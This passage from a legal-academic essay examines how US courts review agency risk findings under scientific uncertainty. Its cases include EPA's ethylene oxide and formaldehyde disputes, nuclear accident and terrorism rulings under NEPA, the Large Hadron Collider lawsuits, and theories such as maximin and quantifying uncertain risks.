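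The refiners had not challenged the method during the comment period, but the court held that EPA still had to justify such a vital assumption. The court found enough support in the record. Refineries had long traded components, and 17 small ones probably could not have made saleable gasoline without traded components. EPA's rule also let refineries trade lead allowances, and the agency's experience with similar schemes suggested that a market would develop.

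EPA added several of the contractor's studies to the public file only two days before it issued the rule, which the court called "highly improper". The court still upheld the final limit because the refiners had not shown that a chance to respond would probably have changed it. It struck down a temporary limit, partly because the record did not show that small refiners could meet it at reasonable cost.

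Both cases are better authority on models in general than on toxicology, since neither model estimated a health risk. In *Small Refiner*, EPA based its health argument mainly on measurements of lead in people's blood.

### Ethylene oxide and a 3,000-fold gap

*Huntsman* involved a disputed health model. Ethylene oxide is a gas used to make antifreeze and plastics and to sterilize medical equipment. In 2020 EPA tightened its rules for certain chemical plants because it estimated that some people living nearby faced a lifetime cancer risk four times what it generally considers acceptable. The estimate relied on a risk value that EPA had completed in 2016 after 18 years of work. According to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Makes Clear Loper Bright Did Not End Deference* (2024), that value puts the cancer risk at one in a million for people who breathe 0.1 parts per trillion. The Texas environmental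 agency estimated a risk about 3,000 times lower at the same concentration.

The two agencies disagreed mainly about the shape of the dose-response curve. EPA used a federal study of workers who had sterilized equipment with the gas. It built several models from about 17,000 individual data points, calculated how well each model fit, and plotted the better ones against average results for groups of workers to see which fit best at low exposures. EPA chose a curve made of two straight pieces, steep at low exposures and flatter at higher ones. Texas used a single shallow line for all exposures. Unlike in the invented example above, the straight line was the less cautious choice here because it gave the lower risk estimate.

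A chemical company and two trade associations challenged almost every step. They pointed out that researchers had few direct measurements of workers' exposure before 1978 and had estimated the rest. EPA replied that the researchers had used records from individual plants and years, and that its Science Advisory Board had called the data the most appropriate available. The challengers also accused EPA of "simply eyeballing" the curves, but EPA had calculated the fit as well as looking at the graphs.

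The challengers' most worrying evidence was a "reality check" by Texas, which applied EPA's curve to the workers in the study. The curve predicted significantly more deaths from lymphoid cancer than had occurred. EPA answered that people who hold jobs tend to be healthier than the general population, so fewer of them would have died of cancer even without the exposure. Texas had allowed for a difference of 15 to 16 percent, while EPA said the data indicated 22 to 28 percent. The challengers' briefs did not respond to this explanation. EPA also found a basic error in a graph that Texas had adjusted to make its line look consistent with the data. The graph showed twice the normal risk of cancer for someone with no added exposure.

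In August 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's estimate. The court gave EPA an "extreme degree of deference" on statistics and modeling, but it went through the objections one by one. It noted that the challengers had not identified any issue they raised during the rulemaking that EPA failed to answer. It acknowledged that the Texas model might have advantages. After *Loper Bright*, the challengers had written to the court, arguing that it now had to interpret the Clean Air Act independently. As Morgan Lewis observes, the opinion does not mention *Loper Bright*, because the dispute was about facts.

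The ruling is persuasive on the record, especially since the challengers did not contest some of EPA's best answers. But it does not establish that EPA's figure is right. Two government agencies' estimates differ by a factor of 3,000 because they disagree about the right model, so the uncertainty is close to deep, and deference only settles which agency gets to choose the model. EPA may also change its position. In 2026 it was considering repealing parts of a separate 2024 rule for plants that sterilize medical equipment. The industry's trade group, EOSA (2026), supported the repeal and called the 2016 risk value flawed. Earthjustice's *Comments on EPA's Proposal to Repeal Public Health Regulations for Ethylene Oxide* objected that EPA had not adequately explained its new position on the value.

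### From tested compounds to untested ones

Sometimes an agency has no direct data on the substance it wants to regulate and must reason from data on a similar one. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1978), which concerned polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of nonflammable liquids that manufacturers used in electrical equipment. PCB molecules have the same basic structure but carry between one and ten chlorine atoms.

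Industry had used the more chlorinated PCBs since 1929, and scientists had studied those most. In the early 1970s, under public pressure, manufacturers switched to less chlorinated PCBs in the hope that they were safer. By 1974 they were producing 40 million pounds a year. In 1977 EPA prohibited factories that made PCBs or put them in electrical equipment from discharging either kind into waterways. Manufacturers instead wanted limits of 50 or 100 parts per billion for two less chlorinated mixtures. They complained that EPA had built an "evidentiary house of cards" out of studies of other chemicals.

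The court upheld the prohibition. The judges read the water pollution law's requirement of an "ample margin of safety" as an instruction to guard against dangers that nobody fully understood yet. The drafting history also showed that Congress expected EPA to consider data on similar substances. As a practical matter, the judges added, EPA could never regulate the many toxic chemicals in use if it had to prove the case against each one from scratch.

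Besides the similarity between the less chlorinated PCBs and the others, EPA had a few recent studies that found ill effects in mammals from the less chlorinated ones, and evidence that they stimulate certain enzymes and might therefore help other substances cause cancer. An industry expert called the inference about cancer highly speculative. The manufacturers also argued that the less chlorinated PCBs break down more easily in living things. The court replied that EPA had to show only that they did not break down well enough, not that they were as bad as the others. This is a good answer, because a difference between two chemicals undermines the comparison only if it is large enough to remove the danger.

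In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the model differed enough from reality for the D.C. Circuit to reject EPA's use of it. EPA had classed methylene diphenyl diisocyanate (MDI), an industrial chemical, as a high-risk air pollutant. It had estimated people's exposure with a general model of how a gas spreads from a typical plant in average weather. Industry presented uncontested evidence that MDI is a solid at 20°C, and even at 37°C, so it would not escape as a gas. As McGarity and Wagner recount, the court thought that EPA had given the public enough notice of the model and had properly answered comments on it. But EPA lost because it could not connect the model to the way MDI behaves, even though the statute was cautious and covered pollutants that "may" be harmful in small quantities.

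An agency can close such a gap with thin evidence. EPA used a laboratory test that imitates acidic liquid seeping through a city landfill to decide whether wastes were hazardous. When it applied the test to mining waste, the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back because EPA had no facts to show that mining waste ever ended up in such conditions. EPA then reported that some of it did. Its evidence came from eyewitnesses who could not document what the waste contained or who had handled it, but the court accepted it in *Association of Battery Recyclers*. In the same case, EPA lost on waste from old gas plants because it had no concrete evidence that anyone was sending that waste to landfills.

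Agencies also borrow exposure figures. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, the 1991 asbestos case, EPA lacked exposure data for some products, so it used data from similar ones. It told the public about this method only after the hearings had closed, and the Fifth Circuit held that the late notice left the rule without adequate support. The court did not say the method was irrational. Its larger objections were that EPA had not properly considered less burdensome measures than a ban, or the dangers of substitute products. It also thought the benefits were too small to justify the cost. By EPA's figures, banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years.

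### Formaldehyde as a hard case

None of these courts decided that an agency's estimate was correct, so accuracy does not explain which agencies won. The winning agencies had usually shown their models to critics and given specific answers to the serious objections. Most of the losing agencies could not explain a particular mismatch, such as using a model of gases for a solid or setting a health goal that contradicted the agency's own science. A statute that required a margin of safety also helped, though EPA lost the MDI case despite having a precautionary statute. *Small Refiner* shows that an agency can win despite some careless work if the record supports its most important assumption.

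The formaldehyde ban fits this pattern less well. A panel of 16 government scientists had found the rat study valid and advised the Commission to presume that formaldehyde could cause cancer in people. The record filled 102 volumes, and the Fifth Circuit acknowledged that the Commission had outlined which parts it relied on, which it rejected and why. The court still vacated the ban for lack of substantial evidence and gave two main reasons.

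The first was the exposure data. Of the 1,164 homes, 827 belonged to people who had complained about the foam, and the Commission never explained why it used them to represent an average home. A Canadian survey found 0.054 ppm of formaldehyde in insulated homes that were the subject of inquiries, 0.040 in insulated homes chosen at random, and 0.034 in homes without the foam. These figures suggest that the choice of homes more than tripled the foam's apparent effect, from 0.006 ppm to 0.020. The Commission objected that the survey ignored the age of the foam, which gives off less gas over time. The criticism was fair, but it did not justify relying on complaints. This part of the ruling is consistent with the other cases.

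The court's second reason was that 240 rats were too few. It wrote that the estimate would have changed "drastically" if 20 more or 20 fewer rats had developed cancer. That is wrong for a simple straight-line model, in which the top figure of 51 in a million would have become about 61 or 41, a modest change by the standards of risk assessment. A model with a more complicated curve might be more sensitive.

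A better objection appears only in a footnote. The same experiment exposed rats to 5.6 and 2.0 ppm without producing a statistically significant number of cancers. A straight line drawn from the result at 14.3 ppm would predict cancer in about 17 percent of the rats at 5.6 ppm, which a study of similar size could hardly have missed. The risk therefore seems to fall much faster than the dose, at least over that range. This does not disprove Global 79's estimate, because the model assumed a straight line only at low doses. But the court said the Commission had put no cancer data into the model except the result at 14.3 ppm.

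The industry also had 11 studies covering 10,000 workers, none of which found a significant increase in cancer. The judges agreed with the Commission that studies of that size would probably miss a risk of 51 in a million, which amounts to half a case among 10,000 people.

The court demanded more precision than other courts had, writing that "[t]o make precise estimates, precise data are required." Yet in discussing whether the foam also irritated people's eyes and throats, it said that an agency must predict the likelihood of injury "at least in general terms". These statements are compatible if the Commission's mistake was to present a rough estimate as an exact one. But the court also complained that the phrase "up to 51 in a million" gave it nothing to review. An agency in the Commission's position could therefore lose for being either too exact or too vague.

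The statute explains part of the difference from the PCB case. The consumer product law required the Commission to weigh the risk against the burden of the ban, and it did not require a margin of safety. It also required substantial evidence, which the Fifth Circuit read as requiring closer review. But the D.C. Circuit had applied the substantial evidence test to PCBs and accepted "strongly contested and merely suggestive proof" of cancer. The wording of the test therefore can't explain the different results, and some of the difference probably comes from the judges. McGarity and Wagner call *Gulf South* a "much criticized" case.

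The CPSC asked for a rehearing, arguing that a New York University animal study closely supported the rat results and that the court had been wrong to require precise estimates of cancer. The court refused in June 1983. A survey of randomly chosen homes would have answered the court's first objection. The second could not practically be answered at the levels found in homes, because at a risk of 51 in a million, researchers would need almost 20,000 rats to expect a single extra tumor.

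## Catastrophic risks with no agreed probability

Researchers could in principle measure the cancer risk from formaldehyde foam by testing enough rats, but an agency that fears an unprecedented disaster has no frequency to cite, and its experts may refuse to give odds at all. US courts have faced this problem mostly in nuclear cases under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Those rulings address when an agency may leave a possible catastrophe out of the required environmental study. They bear only indirectly on whether an agency may regulate because of one.

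### Reactor accidents

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission licensed Duke Power to build two reactors about 17 miles from Charlotte, North Carolina. A local group sued because it thought the Commission had neglected the worst kind of accident. The Commission ranked hypothetical accidents from Class 1, trivial and fairly frequent, to Class 9, in which the steel around the reactor core and three feet of concrete give way together. A Class 9 accident would require every safety system to fail at once. A 1957 government report estimated that such an accident at a reactor one-seventh the size of Duke's could kill up to 3,400 people and injure 43,000.

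Some of the experts behind that report thought a numerical probability would be meaningless and declined to give one. Others put the chance of a major accident between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per year for each large reactor. For two reactors running for 40 years, the chance would be between 1 in 1,250 and 1 in 12.5 million. They all still agreed that the probability was "exceedingly low".

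The D.C. Circuit upheld the license in *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States* (1975). The court said the group had confused the size of the damage with the risk, and added that probability alone is not the risk either. It held that some events are so improbable that they are almost unworthy of consideration, and that the Commission's short discussion was enough. Judge Wright cited the ruling a year later in his *Ethyl* footnote on the limits of precaution. However, the case is weak authority on how to judge a probability estimate, because the group had not challenged the Commission's finding of low probability or the method behind it.

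A 1975 government study then found that Class 9 accidents were significantly more probable than the 1957 report had indicated. In a 1978 ruling reprinted by the Environmental Law Reporter (1979), the D.C. Circuit acknowledged the new study but treated *Carolina* as having settled the matter. The policy changed only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing, then announced in *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act* that it was revising how it considered severe accidents of very low probability.

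### Terrorism at Diablo Canyon

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has argued that it could ignore a risk because nobody could measure its likelihood. A utility wanted to store spent fuel in up to 140 casks at its Diablo Canyon plant on the California coast. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the NRC to study what a terrorist attack on the casks would do to the environment. The NRC refused, arguing in part that the likelihood of an attack on any particular plant "is not quantifiable" and that the study would therefore be useless.

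In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit rejected the NRC's claim that it could not meaningfully assess the risk of an attack without knowing its probability. Even without the odds, an agency can work out how attackers might strike, where a facility is weak and how much radiation would escape. The NRC had already made similar assessments for other purposes. Since 1977 it had required plants to prepare for a hypothetical attack with a set number of attackers and particular weapons. In a 1983 policy statement, it had also recommended using expert judgment when data were scarce, expressed either as subjective probabilities or in words.

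The NRC also objected that the group wanted a worst-case analysis. Until 1986, White House regulations under NEPA required one where important information was missing. The regulation that replaced this requirement still covered catastrophes of low probability, but only if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it was not "based on pure conjecture". The Ninth Circuit agreed that agencies no longer had to study the worst case, but held that the group was asking for the range of effects an attack would probably have. The White House withdrew its NEPA regulations in 2025, but judges still need a way to distinguish remote dangers from imaginary ones, and the 1986 wording is a sensible attempt.

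The court had to distinguish its own earlier ruling on a military communications network. Opponents of that network had argued that it would make nuclear war more likely and would be a target in one, and the court had called both claims too remote and speculative to study. Nobody could estimate the probability of a nuclear war or of a terrorist attack on a nuclear plant. The court distinguished the cases partly by citing the government's large effort to protect nuclear plants from terrorists as evidence that officials took the danger seriously. This distinction is weak because the government also prepares for nuclear war.

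In 2009 the Third Circuit held that the NRC did not have to study an airborne attack on a New Jersey reactor, which created a split with the Ninth Circuit, according to Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009). The Supreme Court had already declined to hear the Ninth Circuit's Diablo Canyon case. The Court has not answered one of the questions in the Justice Department's *Pacific Gas and Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace* brief, which was whether the NRC must consider a risk that is not "sufficiently quantifiable to be meaningful".

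The NRC wrote a supplementary assessment, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the group's challenge to it in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Navy won a similar dispute in the same court over a site in downtown San Diego because it had considered the relevant factors. An agency that examines an unmeasured risk has a good chance of having its decision upheld, even if its opponents find the examination unconvincing.

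### Probability and consequences

The D.C. Circuit's 2012 ruling against the NRC's confidence in a future waste repository also dealt with the pools where reactors store spent fuel. The NRC had concluded that fuel could safely stay at a plant for 60 years after the plant's license ended, up from 30. It had found a very low probability that a pool would lose its water and catch fire, but had not studied the consequences of such a fire.

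In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), the court held that the NRC had to examine the consequences of a spent-fuel pool fire as well as its probability. An agency must consider both unless the probability is effectively zero. It may still conclude that the overall risk is insignificant, and judges will usually defer to that conclusion.

The NRC's reasoning about leaks was worse. It inferred that future leaks from the pools would be harmless because past leaks had done little harm to health. The court replied that the past leaks might have been harmless because of luck or conditions at those sites, and that they showed little about an extra 30 years of storage. The same objection applies when officials dismiss any new danger because nothing terrible has happened yet, if conditions are changing.

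The NRC responded with a much longer study, and opponents sued again. The Natural Resources Defense Council complained that the NRC had never calculated the probability that the country would fail to find a repository site. In *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), the D.C. Circuit accepted the NRC's description of that probability in words, because the agency's rules required numbers only as far as practicable and the challengers had not explained how it could calculate the probability.

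In the same case, the court let the NRC assume that institutions would look after the waste forever. The NRC admitted that their failure would be "catastrophic" but called the probability "remote", because the storage sites were highly visible and the government was unlikely to abandon them. That prediction is reasonable for the next few decades, but the fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years, and it's hard to see what evidence could support it over that period.

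These rulings help an agency that wants to regulate, because they allow it to analyze a catastrophe without a numerical probability. But they concern NEPA's duty to study risks, which never required the NRC to find that a pool fire was a significant danger. A regulatory statute might require such a finding. The Supreme Court's deferential 2025 decision in *Seven County* also makes courts less likely to send such studies back to agencies.

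### Particle colliders and the claim of impossibility

In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A federal trial court in Hawaii dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, that year. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world* (2009) explains that the court found no major federal action for NEPA to cover, because the United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost, and had no say in running the machine.

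In *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), the Ninth Circuit affirmed on a different ground and, like the lower court, did not examine the physics. It held that Wagner had no standing because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. A ruling would not have helped him anyway, since CERN, the European laboratory that owns the collider, was not a party to the case.

The legal scholar Eric Johnson has proposed how a court could. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he recounts how the case for the collider's safety kept changing:

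| Year | Argument for safety | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No collider in the foreseeable future will have enough energy to make a black hole | In 2001 two teams showed that this one might, if space has extra dimensions |
| 2003 | Any black hole will evaporate at once | In 2004 a pioneer of the evaporation theory questioned it |
| 2008 | Some black holes would grow too slowly to matter, and the survival of certain stars rules out the rest | An astrophysicist disputed it, and its authors answered some of his points |

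The last argument relies on cosmic rays, which strike stars with great energy. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, certain dense stars would have disappeared long ago. Johnson's earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), points out that the argument depends on eight observed stars, and that the evidence for five of them comes from a single paper. It also describes how the conclusion was stated more strongly as it moved up through CERN. The physicists who did the work found no risk "of any significance". CERN's safety group, all five of whom worked in its theory division, wrote that there was "no conceivable danger". A CERN policy committee then called the group's report "proof".

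Judges can't check this physics, and most of the experts who can either work with CERN or hope to. Johnson would instead have a court ask how new the theory is, how fast it is changing, how many steps in the reasoning could contain a mistake, whether groupthink could have affected the scientists, and whether they have careers at stake. He would also compare their assessment of the collider with what they say about other risks. The physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from the collider negligible, but when she wrote about the financial crisis she warned that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest.

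A scientist may feel entitled to answer, "If I've made a mistake, point it out." Johnson accepts this as fair among physicists, but rightly rejects it when someone uses the scientist's conclusion to justify exposing the public to danger. His questions can help judge how far to trust the people who did the assessment, but they can't show that the collider is dangerous. The collider has run for years without harm, so his approach would have raised doubts about a conclusion that seems to have been correct. Johnson took no position on whether a court should have stopped the collider.

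Johnson's approach would also need some adjustment for reviewing an agency's risk finding. He had in mind a court that hears witnesses and orders parties to hand over documents, whereas a court reviewing a rule normally sees only the administrative record. Opponents would have to put any evidence of bias into that record during the comment period. Johnson's questions would apply equally to experts who warn of a disaster, since their careers and reputations may also depend on being right.

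### When a tiny estimate may itself be wrong

Johnson draws on Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), who argue in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's figure is never quite the probability of the disaster. It is the probability of the disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

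Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, we think a catastrophe is very unlikely, and put that chance at 1 in 1,000 too. The chance that the report is sound and a catastrophe happens is then about one in a billion. The chance that the report is flawed and a catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is roughly a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Lowering the report's estimate to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

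A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in a paper or calculation is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in top journals. They also examine a safety calculation for an earlier American collider, which put the chance of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the calculation's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be about a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere in it.

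Five years after that collider started running, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. The case relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, but did not allow for the fact that nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. When they corrected for this, they still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion, which shows that a flaw in a reassuring argument does not mean the danger is real.

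The formula matters mainly when someone claims that a catastrophe is practically impossible. If a report instead puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw can raise it to 10.1 percent at most.

The three philosophers supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the probability that the collider would destroy the planet could then be no more than about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody could claim such a low figure without further argument, though nobody could defend a higher one either. The formula therefore leaves the deep uncertainty in one term, the chance of disaster given a flaw.

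A judge has reason to look for a second argument that does not depend on the first, because it helps much more than a lower estimate from the first argument alone. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The collider's 2008 safety paper was stronger than earlier ones partly because it combined several lines of argument. In *Carolina*, a court that took this approach would have asked how the experts reached odds of one in a billion before treating the number as a reason to end its inquiry.

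An agency can't base a risk finding on the formula alone. Complexity and a record of error are enough to show that a company's safety case might be wrong, but to show danger, the agency also needs some reason to think that disaster could follow if the safety case fails.

### Choosing when the reasons run out

Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015) that courts sometimes demand reasons that do not exist. His argument runs roughly as follows:

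1. An agency sometimes can't attach probabilities to the outcomes of its options, and may not know whether more research would help.
2. It still has good reason to make some choice, since delay has consequences too.
3. It may have no good reason to prefer one option to another, in which case even tossing a coin could be rational.
4. A court should therefore uphold the choice without demanding a further reason, though it may check that the agency made a sensible effort to gather information.

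An agency can abuse the claim that a risk cannot be assessed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that it could not assess the risk of terrorism at Diablo Canyon while it was assessing that risk elsewhere. An agency without probabilities may also have more basis for a decision than it seems, because it may still know that one mistake would be reversible and another would not.

The second step causes the most trouble for a risk finding. Many statutes let an agency regulate only if it finds a danger. If the agency has no more reason to believe in the danger than to doubt it, the statute already determines the outcome, and the product stays on the market. Pesticide law set the opposite default by putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Vermeule's argument works better for choices that come after the finding. Once EPA had validly found that leaded gasoline endangered health, it might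 have had no decisive reason to allow 0.5 grams per gallon instead of 0.55, but it had to choose a limit.

Critics object mainly to the fourth step. If an agency doesn't have to explain its choice, a judge can't distinguish an honest guess from a favor to a political ally. Judge Leventhal's defense of broad delegations depended on judges being able to check for this, and under *State Farm* an agency can't justify a decision merely by reciting "substantial uncertainty". Vermeule's supporters can reply that the agency must still explain why its reasons couldn't settle the choice, and that courts can review that explanation. This answers much of the criticism if judges insist on a real explanation.

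In *Thin Rationality Review* (2016), Jacob Gersen and Vermeule extend the argument to agency decisions generally. They write that agencies never have enough time, money or information, so a rational agency will often knowingly settle for an imperfect analysis. They argue that the Supreme Court already accepts this, since agencies had won more than 90 percent of the arbitrariness cases it had decided on the merits since 1982. But the Court hears few such cases and chooses them itself. Across all courts, agencies win closer to 70 percent, and in *Ohio v. EPA* the Supreme Court blocked a plan over a single gap in the agency's explanation.

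### Avoiding the worst case

Cass Sunstein, also at Harvard, considers a rule that tells regulators what to choose when they have no probabilities. His article *Maximin* (2020) takes its title from the rule, which is to compare the worst outcome of each option and pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose an agency has to decide whether to allow an engineered microbe that would be useful to industry:

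| Choice | If the microbe is harmless | If the microbe is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it | $5 billion in benefits | 1 million deaths |
| Ban it | No benefits | No deaths |

The worst result of a ban is the loss of $5 billion in benefits, and the worst result of allowing the microbe is a million deaths. Maximin therefore favors a ban, whatever the odds.

Sunstein thinks maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, is terrible for most regulation. Anyone who followed it strictly would never cross a road. He finds it more attractive when regulators can't assign probabilities, one option could end in catastrophe, and avoiding that option does not cost too much or give up very large gains.

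That last condition is hard to meet. If the microbe might also stop a future pandemic, a ban could lead to a million deaths too, and maximin no longer favors either choice. Sunstein acknowledges this problem, noting that new technologies can bring miracles as well as disasters. Judge Ginsburg made a similar point in the right whale case.

The condition that precaution be cheap also fits awkwardly with some statutes. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA could not defend a finding of unreasonable risk on that ground, because it may consider cost only when it chooses restrictions. Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency cannot give any weight to a catastrophe whose probability it cannot even roughly estimate, however little it would cost to avoid.

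### Estimating anyway

Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, of the University of Chicago, argue that agencies should quantify uncertain effects even when the numbers are rough. In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), they note that agencies often issue expensive rules without estimating all the benefits. An agency that does this must still believe that the benefits are worth the cost, so it has made a guess without disclosing it. If it published the guess, other people could criticize it, and the agency could revise it as evidence came in.

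If we value each life at $10 million, the million deaths the microbe could cause come to $10 trillion. A ban that gives up $5 billion in benefits is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above $5 billion ÷ $10 trillion, or 1 in 2,000. An agency that bans the microbe on the basis of costs and benefits is therefore assuming a probability at least that high, even if its experts decline to name one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public debate about extreme risks, argues that decision-makers have to work with imprecise and contested expert probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

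The usual objection to putting a number on such a risk, which Justice Marshall raised in the benzene case, is that the number will look more certain than it is. A number also gives a court something to criticize, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission's estimate did in the foam insulation case. The experts in the 1957 reactor report who refused to give odds had a legitimate reason, because their colleagues' answers differed by a factor of 10,000 and an average of them would have meant very little.

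Omitting a probability can also mislead people. Johnson describes a talk at CERN in which an audience member praised the physicist John Ellis for "very wisely" not using the word "probability". The listener worried that critics could multiply any figure, however small, by the population of the Earth. The astronomer Martin Rees had put the risk at no more than 1 in 50 million, which for 6.5 billion people means up to 130 expected deaths. Ellis contacted Rees and obtained a statement that Rees had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk.

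Johnson concludes that courts should reason about such risks in words, but his CERN example supports Masur and Posner at least as well, because CERN's words were harder to challenge than a number would have been. An agency could give its experts' full range of estimates, say who declined to answer, and explain what evidence would change the figures. That would give commenters more to test and judges more to review. The law does not require this. In the 2016 nuclear waste ruling, the court accepted a risk assessment in words alone, and even in the benzene case Justice Stevens did not ask for an exact probability.

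### Would *Ethyl* allow action on any imaginable catastrophe?

Judge Wright wrote in *Ethyl* that the risk needed to justify regulation falls as the harm grows. If an agency could act whenever the expected toll reached 50 deaths, it could regulate anything with a 1 in 160 million chance of killing 8 billion people. Hardly anyone can prove that a new technology is safer than that. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger talks a man out of his wallet by promising an enormous reward. *Big Bang, Low Bar* sets the problem aside for artificial intelligence because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny, but this does not resolve it for other cases.

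Wright's footnote, citing *Carolina*, lets courts disregard extremely improbable events. A court can use it to stop an agency whose own experts put the odds at one in a trillion, but not an agency that says nobody knows the odds, because the court then has no probability to call too low.

Wright's requirement of evidence is the better safeguard, as it rules out "hunches or wild guesses". The cancer theory in *Reserve Mining* was unproved, but the agency could describe each step from the plant to the disease and cite some evidence for most of them.

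Ord and colleagues explain why a bare possibility gives no reason to act. Dropping a pencil might destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and without a plausible mechanism neither is more likely. An agency that imagines a disaster from allowing a product must explain why that disaster should carry more weight than an equally imaginary one from banning it. If it can't, it has not made the rational connection between facts and choice that *State Farm* requires.

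Suppose the collider were in the United States and Congress had let an agency restrict any experiment that "may endanger" the public. In 1999 the agency would have had no accepted theory by which a collider could make a black hole, and a court should have struck down a finding of danger. By 2004 the agency could have cited published work showing that the collider might make one, and a leading physicist's doubts about whether the black hole would evaporate. A court applying *Ethyl* might well have upheld a temporary limit. After 2008 the agency would also have had to answer the argument from the eight stars. If it merely replied that physicists had been wrong before, it should have lost, because that reply could be made against any safety argument.

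Judges would still disagree about when a theory is good enough. Wright's sliding scale does not justify accepting a weaker theory when the possible disaster is larger. He let severity reduce the size of the risk that an agency must find, but he separately required a rational basis for finding it. If severity also weakened that second requirement, an agency could make up for missing evidence by describing a worse catastrophe.

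## Refusing to act, or reversing course, on uncertain evidence

Courts defer to an agency's reading of unsettled science whether or not the agency finds a danger. The judges who upheld EPA's lead rule in *Ethyl* said they might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead on the same evidence. An agency can therefore decline to find a danger, or withdraw an earlier administration's finding, and ask for the same deference. The limits on doing so come mostly from a dispute over greenhouse gases that began in 1999 and from a 2026 ruling on soot.

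### Declining to judge

Nineteen environmental organizations petitioned EPA in October 1999 to limit four greenhouse gases from new cars under section 202 of the Clean Air Act. That section requires EPA to set standards for emissions that the Administrator judges to contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Congress added this precautionary wording after *Ethyl*.

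*Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (EPA, 2026) recounts the reasons EPA gave in 2003 for refusing to limit greenhouse gases. The agency argued that these gases were not "air pollutants" under the Clean Air Act. Even if they were, it said, limits would interfere with another agency's fuel-economy rules and with President Bush's preference for voluntary measures, research and international negotiation.

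The Supreme Court rejected both arguments 5–4 in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It held that the Act's definition of "air pollutant" covers "all airborne compounds of whatever stripe". It found EPA's policy reasons irrelevant to whether the gases endanger anyone. EPA could decline to answer that question only if the scientific uncertainty was too profound for a reasoned judgment.

That test is hard to meet under a precautionary statute, because an agency can be unsure how large a danger is and still be able to judge whether one may reasonably be anticipated. Deep uncertainty might sometimes meet the test, but the agency would have to explain why it could not reach even that limited conclusion.

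The Court left EPA free to study the evidence and conclude that the gases posed no danger. It called its review of a refused petition "extremely limited", and judges would have deferred to a reasonable explanation. But EPA's dislike of the regulation that would follow did not justify leaving the question unanswered.

### The 2009 finding

EPA answered the question in December 2009, under a new administration. It found that six greenhouse gases, taken together, endanger public health and welfare, and that emissions from new vehicles contribute to the problem. The finding obliged EPA to set vehicle standards.

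Lead harmed people through direct exposure, but EPA acknowledged that none of the health effects of greenhouse gases came from direct exposure. The harm would come from a warmer climate, with more heat waves, ozone and severe weather. EPA relied on projections of 1.8 to 4°C of warming by 2100, with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 6.4°C. Even the bottom of that range is warming, so EPA could anticipate harm while being very unsure how much warming would occur.

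EPA's treatment of adaptation was easier to criticize. The agency left out the steps people would take to protect themselves because it thought nobody could project them reliably, and it conceded that the result might not match real-world conditions.

Cars and trucks on American roads accounted for 4.3 percent of the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions. EPA admitted that it would usually want a larger share before finding that a source contributed to local pollution, but it accepted this one because otherwise every country and industry could call its own share too small to matter.

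The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation* (2012). It did not require EPA to set a numerical threshold of risk, which fits the court's reasoning in *Ethyl* that danger depends on both probability and severity. It also held that EPA was right to ignore the burdens of regulation. The Supreme Court later reversed part of the ruling, on permits for factories and power plants, but did not review the finding.

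### Three Administrators and one pollutant

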